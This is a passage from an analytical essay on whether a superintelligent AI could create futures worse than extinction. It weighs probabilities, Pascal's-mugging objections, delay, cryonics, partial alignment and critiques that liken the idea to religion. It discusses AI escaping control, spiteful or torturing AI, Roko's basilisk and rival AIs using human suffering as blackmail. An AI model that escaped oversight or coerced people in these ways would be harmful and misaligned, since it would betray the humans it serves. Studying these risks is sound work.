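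The essay gives no probability for the torture layer. Its author declined to analyse it in detail, saying that spreading such ideas makes everything worse. The essay says that Yudkowsky dismisses the possibility whenever it comes up. The author recalls him saying that nobody will get close enough to alignment to build an AI capable of spite, but could not find the remark. In response, the author points to "Sydney", the hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

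When people put a number on *h*, it can change within a single conversation. In the LessWrong discussion about pleasure and pain, the member who blamed evolution guessed that the chance of many people being tortured forever was one in a million or less. If the worst pain was 100 times as intense as the greatest pleasure, the expected loss was 0.000001 × 100 = 0.0001. The member compared this with a 50% chance of a very good future and concluded that expected pleasure was 5,000 times expected suffering.

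The other person answered that language models sometimes claim to be in pain and might come to want revenge. The first member agreed that this raised the chance well above one in a million, and mentioned one in a hundred, but expected any such suffering to be much milder than the worst torture. If it were just as bad, the expected loss would be 0.01 × 100 = 1, twice the expected gain of 0.5, and this one objection would reverse the answer.

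The person who raised the objection suggested 25%, from a 50% chance that language models suffer and a 50% chance that they would want revenge. Adding two more necessary conditions at 50% each, such as an AI escaping control and then choosing torture, would lower the result to about 6%. Estimates like these depend mostly on how many conditions someone lists. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to count, and the experiments on language models do not measure what a superintelligence would do with people in its power.

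### Are bad futures easier to reach than good ones?

Some LessWrong members tried to show that *h* is large by counting the ways a future could go wrong. They listed sadistic programmers, a failed attempt at alignment and a totalitarian government, any one of which could be enough to make the future terrible. One member added that even an untalented writer can invent a convincing dystopia, but hardly anyone can describe a utopia in detail. Another version of the argument is that if far more arrangements of matter contain intense suffering than contain anything people would value, an AI pursuing some unrelated goal is more likely to create suffering by accident than anything of value.

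The philosopher William MacAskill also thinks that very good futures are fragile. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) treats a future's value as a product of several factors. If three factors each reach half of their possible level, the future has 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the value it could have had. But the product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never negative, so this kind of fragility is a reason to expect a small *g*, not a large *h*.

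Counting arrangements has a similar weakness. Suppose that, of a million possible arrangements, 10 contain something valuable, 1,000 contain suffering and the rest contain no minds. Suffering is then 100 times as common as value, but a random choice would produce it only one time in a thousand. An indifferent AI that killed everyone would produce an arrangement without minds. In the discussion of Karnofsky's critique, one member replied that an outcome worse than an empty universe would need "a pretty specific kind" of partly Friendly AI, one that cared about minds but treated them badly.

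This reply is strong against the idea that hell is the default, but it has the same gaps as the argument from indifference. An indifferent AI might still find minds useful, and designers aim for goals that involve people, which are close to Slepnev's pit.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues, more hopefully, that a superintelligence that decided to give humanity a future would have no reason to do it imperfectly, apart from the limit on the resources it set aside. This is plausible if the AI keeps people for their own sake. But an AI that kept them for their labour, or as hostages in a dispute with another AI, could do so perfectly and still make them miserable.

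One LessWrong member suggested that an AI might avoid the worst outcomes without understanding everything humans value. It might be enough to work out what consciousness is and tell the AI what suffering means. That is a smaller task than describing a whole good future, though still an enormous one. An AI with an exact definition of suffering would also be more dangerous if someone reversed its goal from preventing suffering to causing it.

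### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Pascal's mugging is the problem that a tiny probability of an enormous stake can dominate an expected-value calculation. In Yudkowsky's 2007 thought experiment of that name, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of simulated people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but whatever fixed probability you give his story, he can name a number of victims so large that the expected harm outweighs five dollars. Someone who always acted on the calculation would therefore pay anyone who made a large enough threat.

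The argument about hell takes the same form when its advocate claims only that *h* is above zero. A LessWrong member who was frightened of eternal torture argued that even a one-in-a-billion chance would matter because the outcome was so extreme, and recognised this as a negative version of Pascal's mugging. With *g*G at 20, a one-in-a-billion chance outweighs the good only if H is above 20 billion. At *h* = 1%, H needs to exceed only 2,000. Caring about a 1% risk is normal, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that.

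Philosophers and decision theorists have proposed several ways to resist the mugger, and they have different effects here.

A bounded utility function limits how bad any outcome can be. Let *x* be the amount of suffering under the simple sum, and let its badness be 1,000*x*/(*x* + 1,000), which approaches 1,000 but never reaches it. With *g*G still at 20, *h* must then be above 2% to outweigh the good, however long the torment lasts. This rules out the one-in-a-billion case, but it also means that the size of a very large catastrophe hardly matters. Suffering of 9,000 counts as 900 and suffering of 99,000 counts as 990, so a catastrophe eleven times as large counts as only a tenth worse. The answer also depends on where a person sets the limit.

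Hanson proposed a penalty on claims that one person can decide the fate of a huge number of others. Very few people can be in that position, so the probability that you are one of them should fall roughly in proportion to the number affected. A mugger who raises his threat from a million victims to a billion makes himself a thousand times less believable and gains nothing. The penalty equally weakens the claim that one donor's choice will decide whether 10¹⁶ minds suffer and the claim that the donor could make them happy. It has less effect on the personal version of the argument, where there is one victim and H is large because the torment is long or intense.

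A third response is to ignore every probability below some cut-off, say one in a million. This rule excludes a one-in-a-billion chance of hell and keeps a 1% chance. But the result depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. If there were 1,000 separate routes to hell, each with a probability of one in ten million, a person who considered them one at a time would ignore them all. Together they would amount to one in ten thousand, a hundred times the cut-off.

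Equally extreme good outcomes might cancel the bad ones, but only if the two are almost exactly as likely. A superintelligence able to produce unimaginable torment could presumably also produce unimaginable bliss. Suppose that bliss is worth a trillion units, torment is worth minus a trillion, and torment has a probability of one in a billion. The expected loss from torment is then 1,000. If bliss is 1% less likely than torment, it offsets only 990 of that loss, and the remaining 10 is half the expected value of the ordinary good outcome. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within 1%. Anyone who thinks that no amount of pleasure can make up for the worst torment will reject the cancellation even if the probabilities are equal.

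The comparison with the mugger is therefore fair only to people who rely on the mere possibility of the outcome, not to those who can give reasons for an *h* of around 1%. The mechanisms in the near-miss and extortion arguments are partial reasons, because they describe how the outcome could come about, which the mugger never does. But they do not show that the probability is closer to 1% than to one in a billion.

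### Delay

The conclusion with the most public support in recent years is to wait. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares called for an international ban on research towards superintelligence, partly because humanity would not get a second try. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website of his book with Yudkowsky, adds that backing off is the best option for people alive now and for the long-term future. The main argument is about extinction, so it does not need a value for *h*. A risk of hell would strengthen it, provided later attempts were safer.

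Humanity as a whole does not die of old age, so delay harms it less than it harms an individual. With the figures above, and leaving hell aside, a later attempt is worth 40 to humanity and an immediate one 20. Even with a 15% chance that nuclear war or another disaster would end the project in the meantime, waiting would be worth 34.

The 2025 essay on the layers of doom uses different figures and reaches the opposite conclusion. It gives a 30-year pause a 15% chance of ending in a nuclear war that leaves humanity permanently without industry. It gives going ahead a 10% chance of producing machines that kill everyone but create a future 70% as good as a human future among the stars. If that human future is worth 100 and permanent poverty on Earth roughly 0, waiting is worth 85 and going ahead is worth 90 + 7 = 97. The essay leaves torture out of this comparison. If one percentage point of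 the good outcome's probability went instead to a hellish outcome worth −H, going ahead would be worth 96 − 0.01H, and waiting would be better once H passed 1,100. This assumes that waiting carries no risk of the hellish outcome.

In January 2026 Yudkowsky debated AI with three other veterans of the Extropians list, Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. *An extropian festival* (Mindplex, 2026) summarises the debate, and its writer openly favours building AI. More stressed that everyone alive is dying of old age and that AI could help prevent it. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Other participants preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to a demand for perfect safety. In Mindplex's account,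 the choice was between extinction and death from ageing, and nobody raised the possibility of anything worse.

*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* recommends bringing that possibility into public debate. The essay argues that suffering is less likely than extinction but more likely to move people in power, who have heard many warnings of extinction and carried on. It suggests that journalists who ask technology leaders for their "p(doom)" also ask for their "P(suffering)". It also proposes that engineers never build a system that allows long-term forced obedience, a rule they could test. One reader doubted that warnings were failing because "you and all your children and grandchildren might die" sounded too mild. The reader also pointed out that suffering risks are more speculative than extinction, which makes them harder to defend as a priority. The essay gives no probability of suffering, so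 readers can't tell how much less likely than extinction it is meant to be.

### Making the worst outcomes less likely

Tomasik drew a different conclusion in a 2011 essay on the risks of astronomical future suffering. He thought that if humans or their machines spread through space, they would probably create much more suffering than Earth contains now. They might take wild animals to other planets, simulate sentient creatures and run subroutines that can suffer. Someone whose main aim is to reduce suffering would then have less reason to prevent extinction and more reason to improve whatever future comes about. Tomasik also urged such people to cooperate with those who want humanity to spread.

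The researchers who now study s-risks, many of them connected with the Center on Long-Term Risk, turned this into a research programme. They argue that public discussion tends to present extinction and utopia as the only possible endings, so few people work on futures that are neither. A neglected problem may offer easy gains.

The three-outcome sum shows when this programme makes sense. Suppose again that a good future has a 20% chance and a hellish one 1%. One project moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival, split 20 to 1 between good and hellish futures. A second project reduces the probability of hell from 1% to 0.9%, with the difference going to a neutral outcome. At H = 100, the first project is worth about 0.9 and the second 0.1. At H = 2,000, the first is worth nothing and the second is worth 2. The two projects are worth the same when H is about 645.

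The second project has the advantage that almost nobody opposes it. People who disagree about whether humanity should survive no matter what can still agree that an AI should not be easy to turn into a torturer. Examples of such work include keeping the design of the first powerful AI far from designs that would cause torment, giving AIs safe backup goals, and making failed bargains between AIs less destructive. Nobody knows whether anyone can reduce *h* by a tenth, because nobody can measure *h* before or after the attempt.

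### Could attempts at alignment make things worse?

In the discussion of Karnofsky's critique, one LessWrong member conceded that a dedicated team might fail to make an AI Friendly, but argued that not trying would almost certainly lead to an unfriendly one, while trying offered some chance of success. Another member replied that this overlooked an outcome worse than extinction. This member valued a universe without minds at zero, and argued that as the Singularity Institute's work made plain extinction less likely, it made a partly Friendly AI more likely, which might create a world worse than an empty one. The member held this view tentatively and offered to withdraw it if it implied that only suffering matters, since almost any attempt to prevent extinction also makes bad futures more likely.

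Both members can be right. Suppose that a careful attempt has a 10% chance of a good outcome and a 1% chance of hell, while a careless one has a 1% chance of a good outcome and a 0.1% chance of hell. If G is 100, the careful attempt is worth 10 − 0.01H and the careless one 1 − 0.001H. The careful attempt is ten times as likely to end in hell, but it is the better choice as long as H is below 1,000. If H is above 1,000, both attempts are worse than extinction, and the careful one is the worse of the two.

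Will Newsome, another member, doubted that anyone could say which kind of attempt was more likely to end in hell, and saw no overwhelming argument either way. He thought an AI designed to be Friendly might have goals so stable that it ignored outside influences that would have softened a messier machine. But he did not expect even an unfriendly AI to kill everyone, because it would gain little by doing so and might fear the disapproval of older alien AIs or of whoever was simulating the universe. A different member suggested that an AI might treat a bungled attempt to make it Friendly as a continuing threat, but when questioned rated the chance as fairly low.

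A later LessWrong post made a much broader case against alignment. Its author accepted that an unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone but considered this the lesser evil, since the victims would have died within a century anyway. The author argued that an aligned AI would serve whoever controlled it, and that most people hate some group enough to want its members to suffer, or at least not to care if they do. Uploading their minds would let a ruler torture them without limit. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* adds that aligning a single AI could give its rivals a reason to torture humans, because they could then use human suffering to blackmail it.

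Many readers objected to the author's picture of human nature. They said that extreme torture is rare, and that ordinary cruelty often comes from fear, scarcity or social pressure that a superintelligence could remove. One reader doubted that any of the few people able to solve alignment were trying to use it for evil. The author replied that cruelty needs only a few willing people and a larger number who don't care, as in slave-owning societies. That is a serious point about who controls the AI. It supports limits on anyone's power to use an AI against others, but it gives no reason to prefer that alignment fail.

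The author also compared an aligned AI only with extinction. A reader asked whether the sensible conclusion would be to oppose building more advanced AI at all, though they thought this had no chance of success. Even someone who puts H at 10,000 in the earlier table should choose an ordinary life over extinction if both are available.

Another reader applied the worry to machines with narrow goals, like the limited first AI that Yudkowsky recommends. Such a machine might prevent other AIs from taking over while people worked out what they wanted. But if the machine cannot tell a utopia from a hell, it won't stop people from building a hell. Attendees at the AI safety summit broadly agreed that the dangers of aligned AI, such as a permanent authoritarian government, deserve much more attention, but they did not conclude that alignment research should stop.

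### Cryonics

Cryonics raises the question in its simplest form because the alternative is death. If *r* is the chance of revival, and *g* and *h* now stand for the chances of a good or hellish life after it, then signing up is worth

*r*(*g*G − *h*H)

before its cost. A small *r* makes cryonics a poor use of money, but it cannot turn a bad bargain into a good one, because *r* multiplies the good and the bad equally. What matters is who would bother to revive a frozen person. An indifferent AI would not, so most of the futures in which everyone dies drop out of the sum. Relatives, doctors or a Friendly AI might do so out of kindness. Somebody who wanted workers, subjects for experiments or victims might do so too, although a superintelligence that could create new minds would seldom need old ones.

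If kind revivers are 20 times as likely as cruel ones, and G is 100, cryonics stops being worthwhile when H reaches 2,000, the same limit as for building the AI. Den Otter's remark that he had nothing to lose is correct only if *h* is zero. A reader of the post against alignment had long avoided cryonics because they expected anyone with power over them to create a situation worse than death, however good that person's intentions. Both positions treat the ratio of good to bad revivals as certain, when it is unknown.

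A few frightened people have asked whether the risk is a reason to end their own lives. LessWrong members who answered one of them said it was not. They pointed out that nobody knows the probabilities, that anxiety makes a remote possibility feel like an immediate danger, and that a good future is much more likely than endless torture. They urged the person to talk to other people about it, and one offered to talk by phone.

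## Is the idea religious fear in technical language?

Nobody can measure the chance of a hellish Singularity, so people who estimate it may be relying on ideas they absorbed long before they heard of AI. Many critics think hell is one of those ideas. Others suspect that talk of a hellish Singularity serves political interests or comes from an unusual fear of death.

### Heaven without the damned

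In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, lists three main features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He finds the same features in popular science books about robotics, above all those by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) explains that these authors feel alienated from a body that learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies within decades. Their new world is cyberspace, and the upload replaces the glorified body. Simulating the dead becomes resurrection because they consider the copy as good as the original. Ancient authors attribute the change to God and modern ones to evolution, but both regard it as inevitable. Kurzweil called his own work a "spiritual quest". Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse*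 (2026) describes the same hope that technology will mend a broken world, extend the body's life and free the mind from matter.

Geraci told AI and Faith that the match with Protestant ideas of history and salvation was perfect. But the books he discusses are mostly about the saved, so if Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed from Christianity, they left out hell. Moravec saw little danger of malicious machines because he expected that "antisocial software would sell poorly". Geraci finds darker futures in science fiction, whose authors look for ways uploading and superintelligence could go wrong. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), for example, some machines use uploaded human minds as currency.

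The scenarios in which people suffer resemble hell to different degrees.

| Feature of hell | Roko's basilisk | A near miss | Uploads forced to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superior mind judges how people lived | Yes | No | No |
| The suffering is a punishment | Yes | No | No |
| The dead return | Only if they died before the AI arrived | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Other people are saved | Yes | Not necessarily | The owners may live well |
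| Nobody can leave | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The basilisk closely resembles hell, but the other two share little with it except that there is no way out. So a critic who treats the basilisk as typical will overestimate how religious the whole idea is.

Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence* compares Roko's AI to the God of Jonathan Edwards, the minister who told a congregation in Enfield, Connecticut, in July 1741 that God's wrath was burning against sinners. But Edwards thought his listeners were in danger whether or not he warned them. Under Roko's argument, the warning itself put people at risk, because those who had never heard of the danger were safe.

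### Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that someone who cannot tell whether God exists should live as a believer. If the reward for belief is infinite, any probability above zero that God exists gives belief an infinite expected value, which outweighs any finite pleasure the believer gives up. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines how Roko's argument draws on older religious arguments of this kind. In Roko's version, a person donates money to avoid an enormous punishment instead of living piously to gain an infinite reward.

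But unlike the God of Pascal's wager, Roko's AI will exist only if people build it. Suppose 1,000 people hear the threat and the project needs their money. If they all refuse, there will be no AI and no punishment. Each person who pays becomes safer but makes the others' punishment more likely.

Some critics have also compared donations towards Friendly AI to indulgences, which medieval Christians bought to reduce their punishment after death. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post, replies that sites such as RationalWiki describe the basilisk as an argument people use to raise money, without giving an example of anyone doing so. Other sites then repeated the claim.

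### What a resemblance can show

Stross believes that the religious pattern extends well beyond the basilisk. He remembers the Extropians list as full of "some interesting and very odd people", and told AFP that relatively bright former Christians with an interest in technology had gone on to "reinvent religion". He was talking about what the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres call TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements. They include transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism (which tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future). In Scientific American, Stross calls TESCREAL "essentially a theological program" and traces part of it to the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov, who wanted science to raise the dead.

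The 2016 LessWrong survey gives Stross some support. Of those who answered its questions about religion, 84.2% held no religious views, but only 29.9% came from families with no religious views. Most had therefore grown up around some kind of religion, though this does not show that religion affected their opinions about AI.

Even if religious fear did shape their opinions, those opinions could still be correct. A reader who signed as "Utilitarian" made this point in the comments on *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a post by the rhetoric scholar Dale Carrico on the blog Amor Mundi. The reader observed that people take both homeopathic remedies and antibiotics because they want to get well, and that antibiotics still work.

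LessWrong members gave a similar answer to a paper by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues that called belief in the Singularity fideistic, meaning based on faith instead of reason. In *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a discussion of one of Stross's essays, a member wrote that if Bringsjord and his colleagues had reasons to think the Singularity improbable, they should just give those reasons.

According to *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, Bostrom instead denies that transhumanism is a religious movement on the grounds that many transhumanists are experts in science or philosophy. This defence is less convincing, since plenty of scientists and philosophers are religious. Geraci thinks the religious claims in these books deserve public debate whether or not the books' predictions are accurate, and he does not claim to have refuted anyone.

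Stross has also argued against the Singularity without mentioning religion. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes a 2011 essay in which he predicted no explosion of machine intelligence, fast or slow. Instead, people would live among increasingly "solicitous" machines that sensed and responded to their needs. Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity* reproduces a passage in which Stross admitted that he could not prove this. But his prediction is about technology, and events can show whether it is right.

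The resemblance to hell does weaken one kind of evidence, which is the fact that intelligent people find the idea compelling. Suppose you start by thinking there is a 1% chance that the danger is real. If the idea would catch on 80% of the time when the danger was real and only 8% of the time when it was not, its popularity should raise your estimate to about 9%:

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.08) ≈ 0.09

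But a culture that has told stories about hell for centuries might adopt the idea 60% of the time even if it were baseless, so the idea's popularity should raise your estimate only to about 1.3%. These figures are invented, but they show why popularity is weaker evidence for a familiar story. A specific mechanism, such as an AI that values survival and ignores pain, has to be judged on its own merits.

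Geraci gives some evidence that religion affects what people expect of machines. When Japanese factories introduced industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers offered flowers. He thinks a tradition in which objects can have a spirit helps explain why robots are welcome in Japanese public life. He does not examine whether people in Japan are also less afraid of machines tormenting humans. The answer would be hard to predict, because Japanese Buddhism also has vivid hells, although a stay in them eventually ends.

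### Millennial habits and borrowed stories

James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, took the comparison with religion seriously without rejecting futurism. In a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he argued that secular forecasters are prone to the same biases as religious millennialists, who expect a sudden and total transformation of the world. Some are too optimistic or too pessimistic. Some become fatalistic and think nothing they do will matter, or messianic and think everything depends on them.

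The early debate has possible examples of each. In 1998 Yudkowsky was sure that the Powers would be ethical. A year later he was unconcerned about malevolent Powers, partly because he thought humans could make little difference. Den Otter wanted a small club to upload together before anyone else could. A hostile commenter on Amor Mundi recalled a 2004 message to the SL4 mailing list whose writer blamed himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI. The commenter, who was writing from memory, said nobody on the list had seemed to find the remark outrageous.

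These biases may lead someone with a taste for catastrophe to exaggerate the danger of a machine hell, or someone who expects salvation to overlook it. Hughes's account could therefore explain why the Extropians said so little about fates worse than death as easily as why anyone feared them.

Yudkowsky warned against a related mistake in a 2007 blog post about fictional evidence. When he mentioned advanced AI, people tended to bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He objected that a film's writers choose each detail to suit the plot, yet viewers may treat the story like a case from history. Even those who reject the film's prediction may use it as a starting point and adjust their own forecast only slightly. Each added detail also makes a story less probable, even if it makes the story seem more convincing.

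Stross, who writes science fiction himself, agrees. In Scientific American he writes that science fiction authors are entertainers who need to earn a living, and that any foresight they show is "strictly coincidental". He compares the genre to a language model trained on the output of earlier ones, because authors recycle one another's material. Ten novels about a sadistic computer may therefore all repeat a single idea.

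Not everyone who thought the Singularity could be worse than death met Yudkowsky's standard of not treating fiction as evidence. Vinge was a novelist, but his essay argued from the way humans treat animals. Yudkowsky himself broke the standard in 1999, before he had stated it, when he borrowed the "Perversion" from Vinge's fiction without giving it a motive. In 2004 he cited two stories about smothering, protective machines, mainly to say that real failures would be unlike them. Tomasik, Sotala and Gloor relied more on mechanisms and on real cases, such as factory farms and gladiators. These cases show that people permit terrible suffering, but they don't show what a superintelligence would do. One LessWrong member clearly failed the standard by arguing that bad futures are common because dystopias are easy to write, which doesn't make them more likely to come true.

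Fiction might still influence what people build. *Scientific American* repeats a 2021 joke by the writer Alex Blechman, in which a technology company proudly announces that it has created the Torment Nexus from a novel called *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*. Stross thinks today's billionaires have made this mistake with the books they read as teenagers. Language models also learn from fiction, so stories about cruel machines could affect how real machines behave, even though the stories are not evidence of how machines would have behaved without them.

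### Who benefits from the talk?

Carrico's criticism is mainly political. In 2007 he attacked what he called "superlative" futurism on his blog, Amor Mundi. He used the word for talk that inflates practical questions about medicine, computing and manufacturing into hopes of immortality, superintelligence and limitless abundance. He made four charges:

1. People who identify with a particular future cut themselves off from everyone else.
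2. They trust a technical elite to make decisions that belong to the public.
3. They treat progress as an automatic accumulation of technical power, when it depends on social choices.
4. They expect that power to bring so much abundance that politics becomes unnecessary.

He thought these tendencies were anti-democratic and helped corporate and military interests, even when the futurists themselves held progressive views.

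A commenter who had co-founded the Immortality Institute, a group that promotes life extension, replied that a threat's political uses do not determine how likely it is. He imagined Carrico at the first atomic test, arguing that the bomb could not work because it would suit the neoconservatives. The bomb "obeys the laws of physics, not the laws of rhetoric," he wrote, so it would explode anyway.

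Later that month the reader "Utilitarian" summarised Carrico's position in ten points and answered each one. "Utilitarian" accepted several, including that literal immortality was radically unlikely and that some AI developers had made absurd forecasts for years, and wanted to separate their remaining disagreements about technology from those about values. Bostrom's argument about the size of the future had persuaded "Utilitarian" to give less weight to near-term well-being, while Carrico cared more about solving present problems.

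Carrico replied in the same comments that discussion of existential risk had come to resemble the language of terrorism and security, which governments use to concentrate police power and to fund the already rich in the name of defence. He did not object to discussing such risks democratically. He refused to discuss whether superintelligence was feasible until its advocates convinced him that they knew what "intelligent" meant. He also put the chance of building one on purpose close to zero, but gave no argument for this. His estimate looks less plausible now that deliberately built systems have become more capable, although nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

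His worry about power is more persuasive, and it applies especially to fates worse than death. Suppose again that a good future is worth 100 and a hellish one −10,000. Removing a 1% chance of hell is then worth 100, as much as replacing certain extinction with a certain good future. A government that accepted those figures could use them to justify almost any restriction on its citizens, or even a war. That danger is a reason to be careful about who acts on the argument, but it does not make the hellish future less likely.

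Torres, a former transhumanist, has made a more recent version of the political charge. The interviewer in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (Sirius, 2023) presents Torres's view that these movements trivialise the suffering of people alive now by giving more weight to trillions who may live later. Torres has quoted Bostrom's calculation, which gives a 1% chance to a future with 10⁵² digital lives. Cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is then, in Bostrom's words, "worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". Multiplying the figures gives an even larger number, 10³⁰ lives. The same method could make a tiny reduction in the chance of 10⁵² miserable lives outweigh every problem on Earth.

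As an example of this attitude, Torres said the brother of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried had discussed buying the island nation Nauru so that effective altruists could survive a disaster that killed up to 99.9% of humanity. The interviewer, R. U. Sirius, had edited a transhumanist magazine and doubted that such views were widespread. As he remembered it, transhumanists between 2007 and 2010 mostly talked about longer lives and other enhancements, and uploads were a very speculative topic. Torres agreed that the movement was varied and said the acronym was meant to capture its worst aspects.

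Whether the complaint that this talk diverts attention is correct depends on how the people who worry about the danger would otherwise have spent their time and money, not on whether the danger is real. A charity could neglect people who are starving today to prevent a real disaster in the next century, while people who worry about an imaginary danger might otherwise have done nothing for anyone. So few researchers have studied futures worse than extinction that the subject can hardly have diverted much so far.

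Torres has separate reasons for thinking that the Singularity probably won't happen. In the Sirius interview they said that a climate catastrophe might disrupt civilisation first, and that they saw no obvious path from systems like ChatGPT to superintelligence, though they added that AI was not their area of expertise. These reasons bear on whether the forecast is true and don't depend on what its believers think about the poor.

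### A fear of death?

Torres also suggests a psychological explanation. They told Sirius that early transhumanists valued a posthuman civilisation partly because they might live to enjoy it, or might join it after being frozen and revived. Torres recalled Yudkowsky describing how he grew up believing he would live forever, and Torres thought that facing his own mortality had been traumatic for him. Geraci quotes Moravec expressing horror at the knowledge lost when a person dies, which fits this explanation.

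This is good evidence that some leading figures hated death, but not that they feared it more than most people do, because nobody in these exchanges compares them with anyone else. A person may also sign up for cryonics out of hope or curiosity. Terror of dying also does not easily explain Yudkowsky's willingness in 1998 to die for the Singularity.

The idea's advocates seem to have feared death less than others in the debate, though they should have feared it most if that fear had produced the idea. Den Otter wanted above all to survive, and he barely considered anything worse than being killed. Yudkowsky called death "a great evil" and usually treated extinction as the likely result of failure. Tomasik, who did much more to develop the idea, started from a concern about suffering. Roko, who invented the basilisk, gave death less weight relative to torture than Shulman did. These are too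 few people to prove a pattern.

People could hope to escape death and still believe in something worse, because the technology that would let a person live for millions of years would also let someone else keep that person alive for as long. Christian doctrine is similar in that heaven and hell both require people to survive death. A lifespan of eighty years limits how long a person can suffer, so people who expect uploading to remove that limit have a new reason to ask who will control the machine that runs them. They can consistently want both to abolish unwanted death and to keep the freedom to die.

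Carrico's explanation fits this fear better than fear of death does. He wrote on Amor Mundi that hopes and fears about technology are really about agency, and swing between omnipotence and impotence. He thought people who calculate the odds of a "Robot God" are often reflecting on how powerful or powerless technological change makes them feel. A machine that controlled everything you experience and would not let you die would leave you in an extreme state of powerlessness. Carrico gave no evidence that this is the source of the fear, and powerlessness is a sensible thing to fear in any case.
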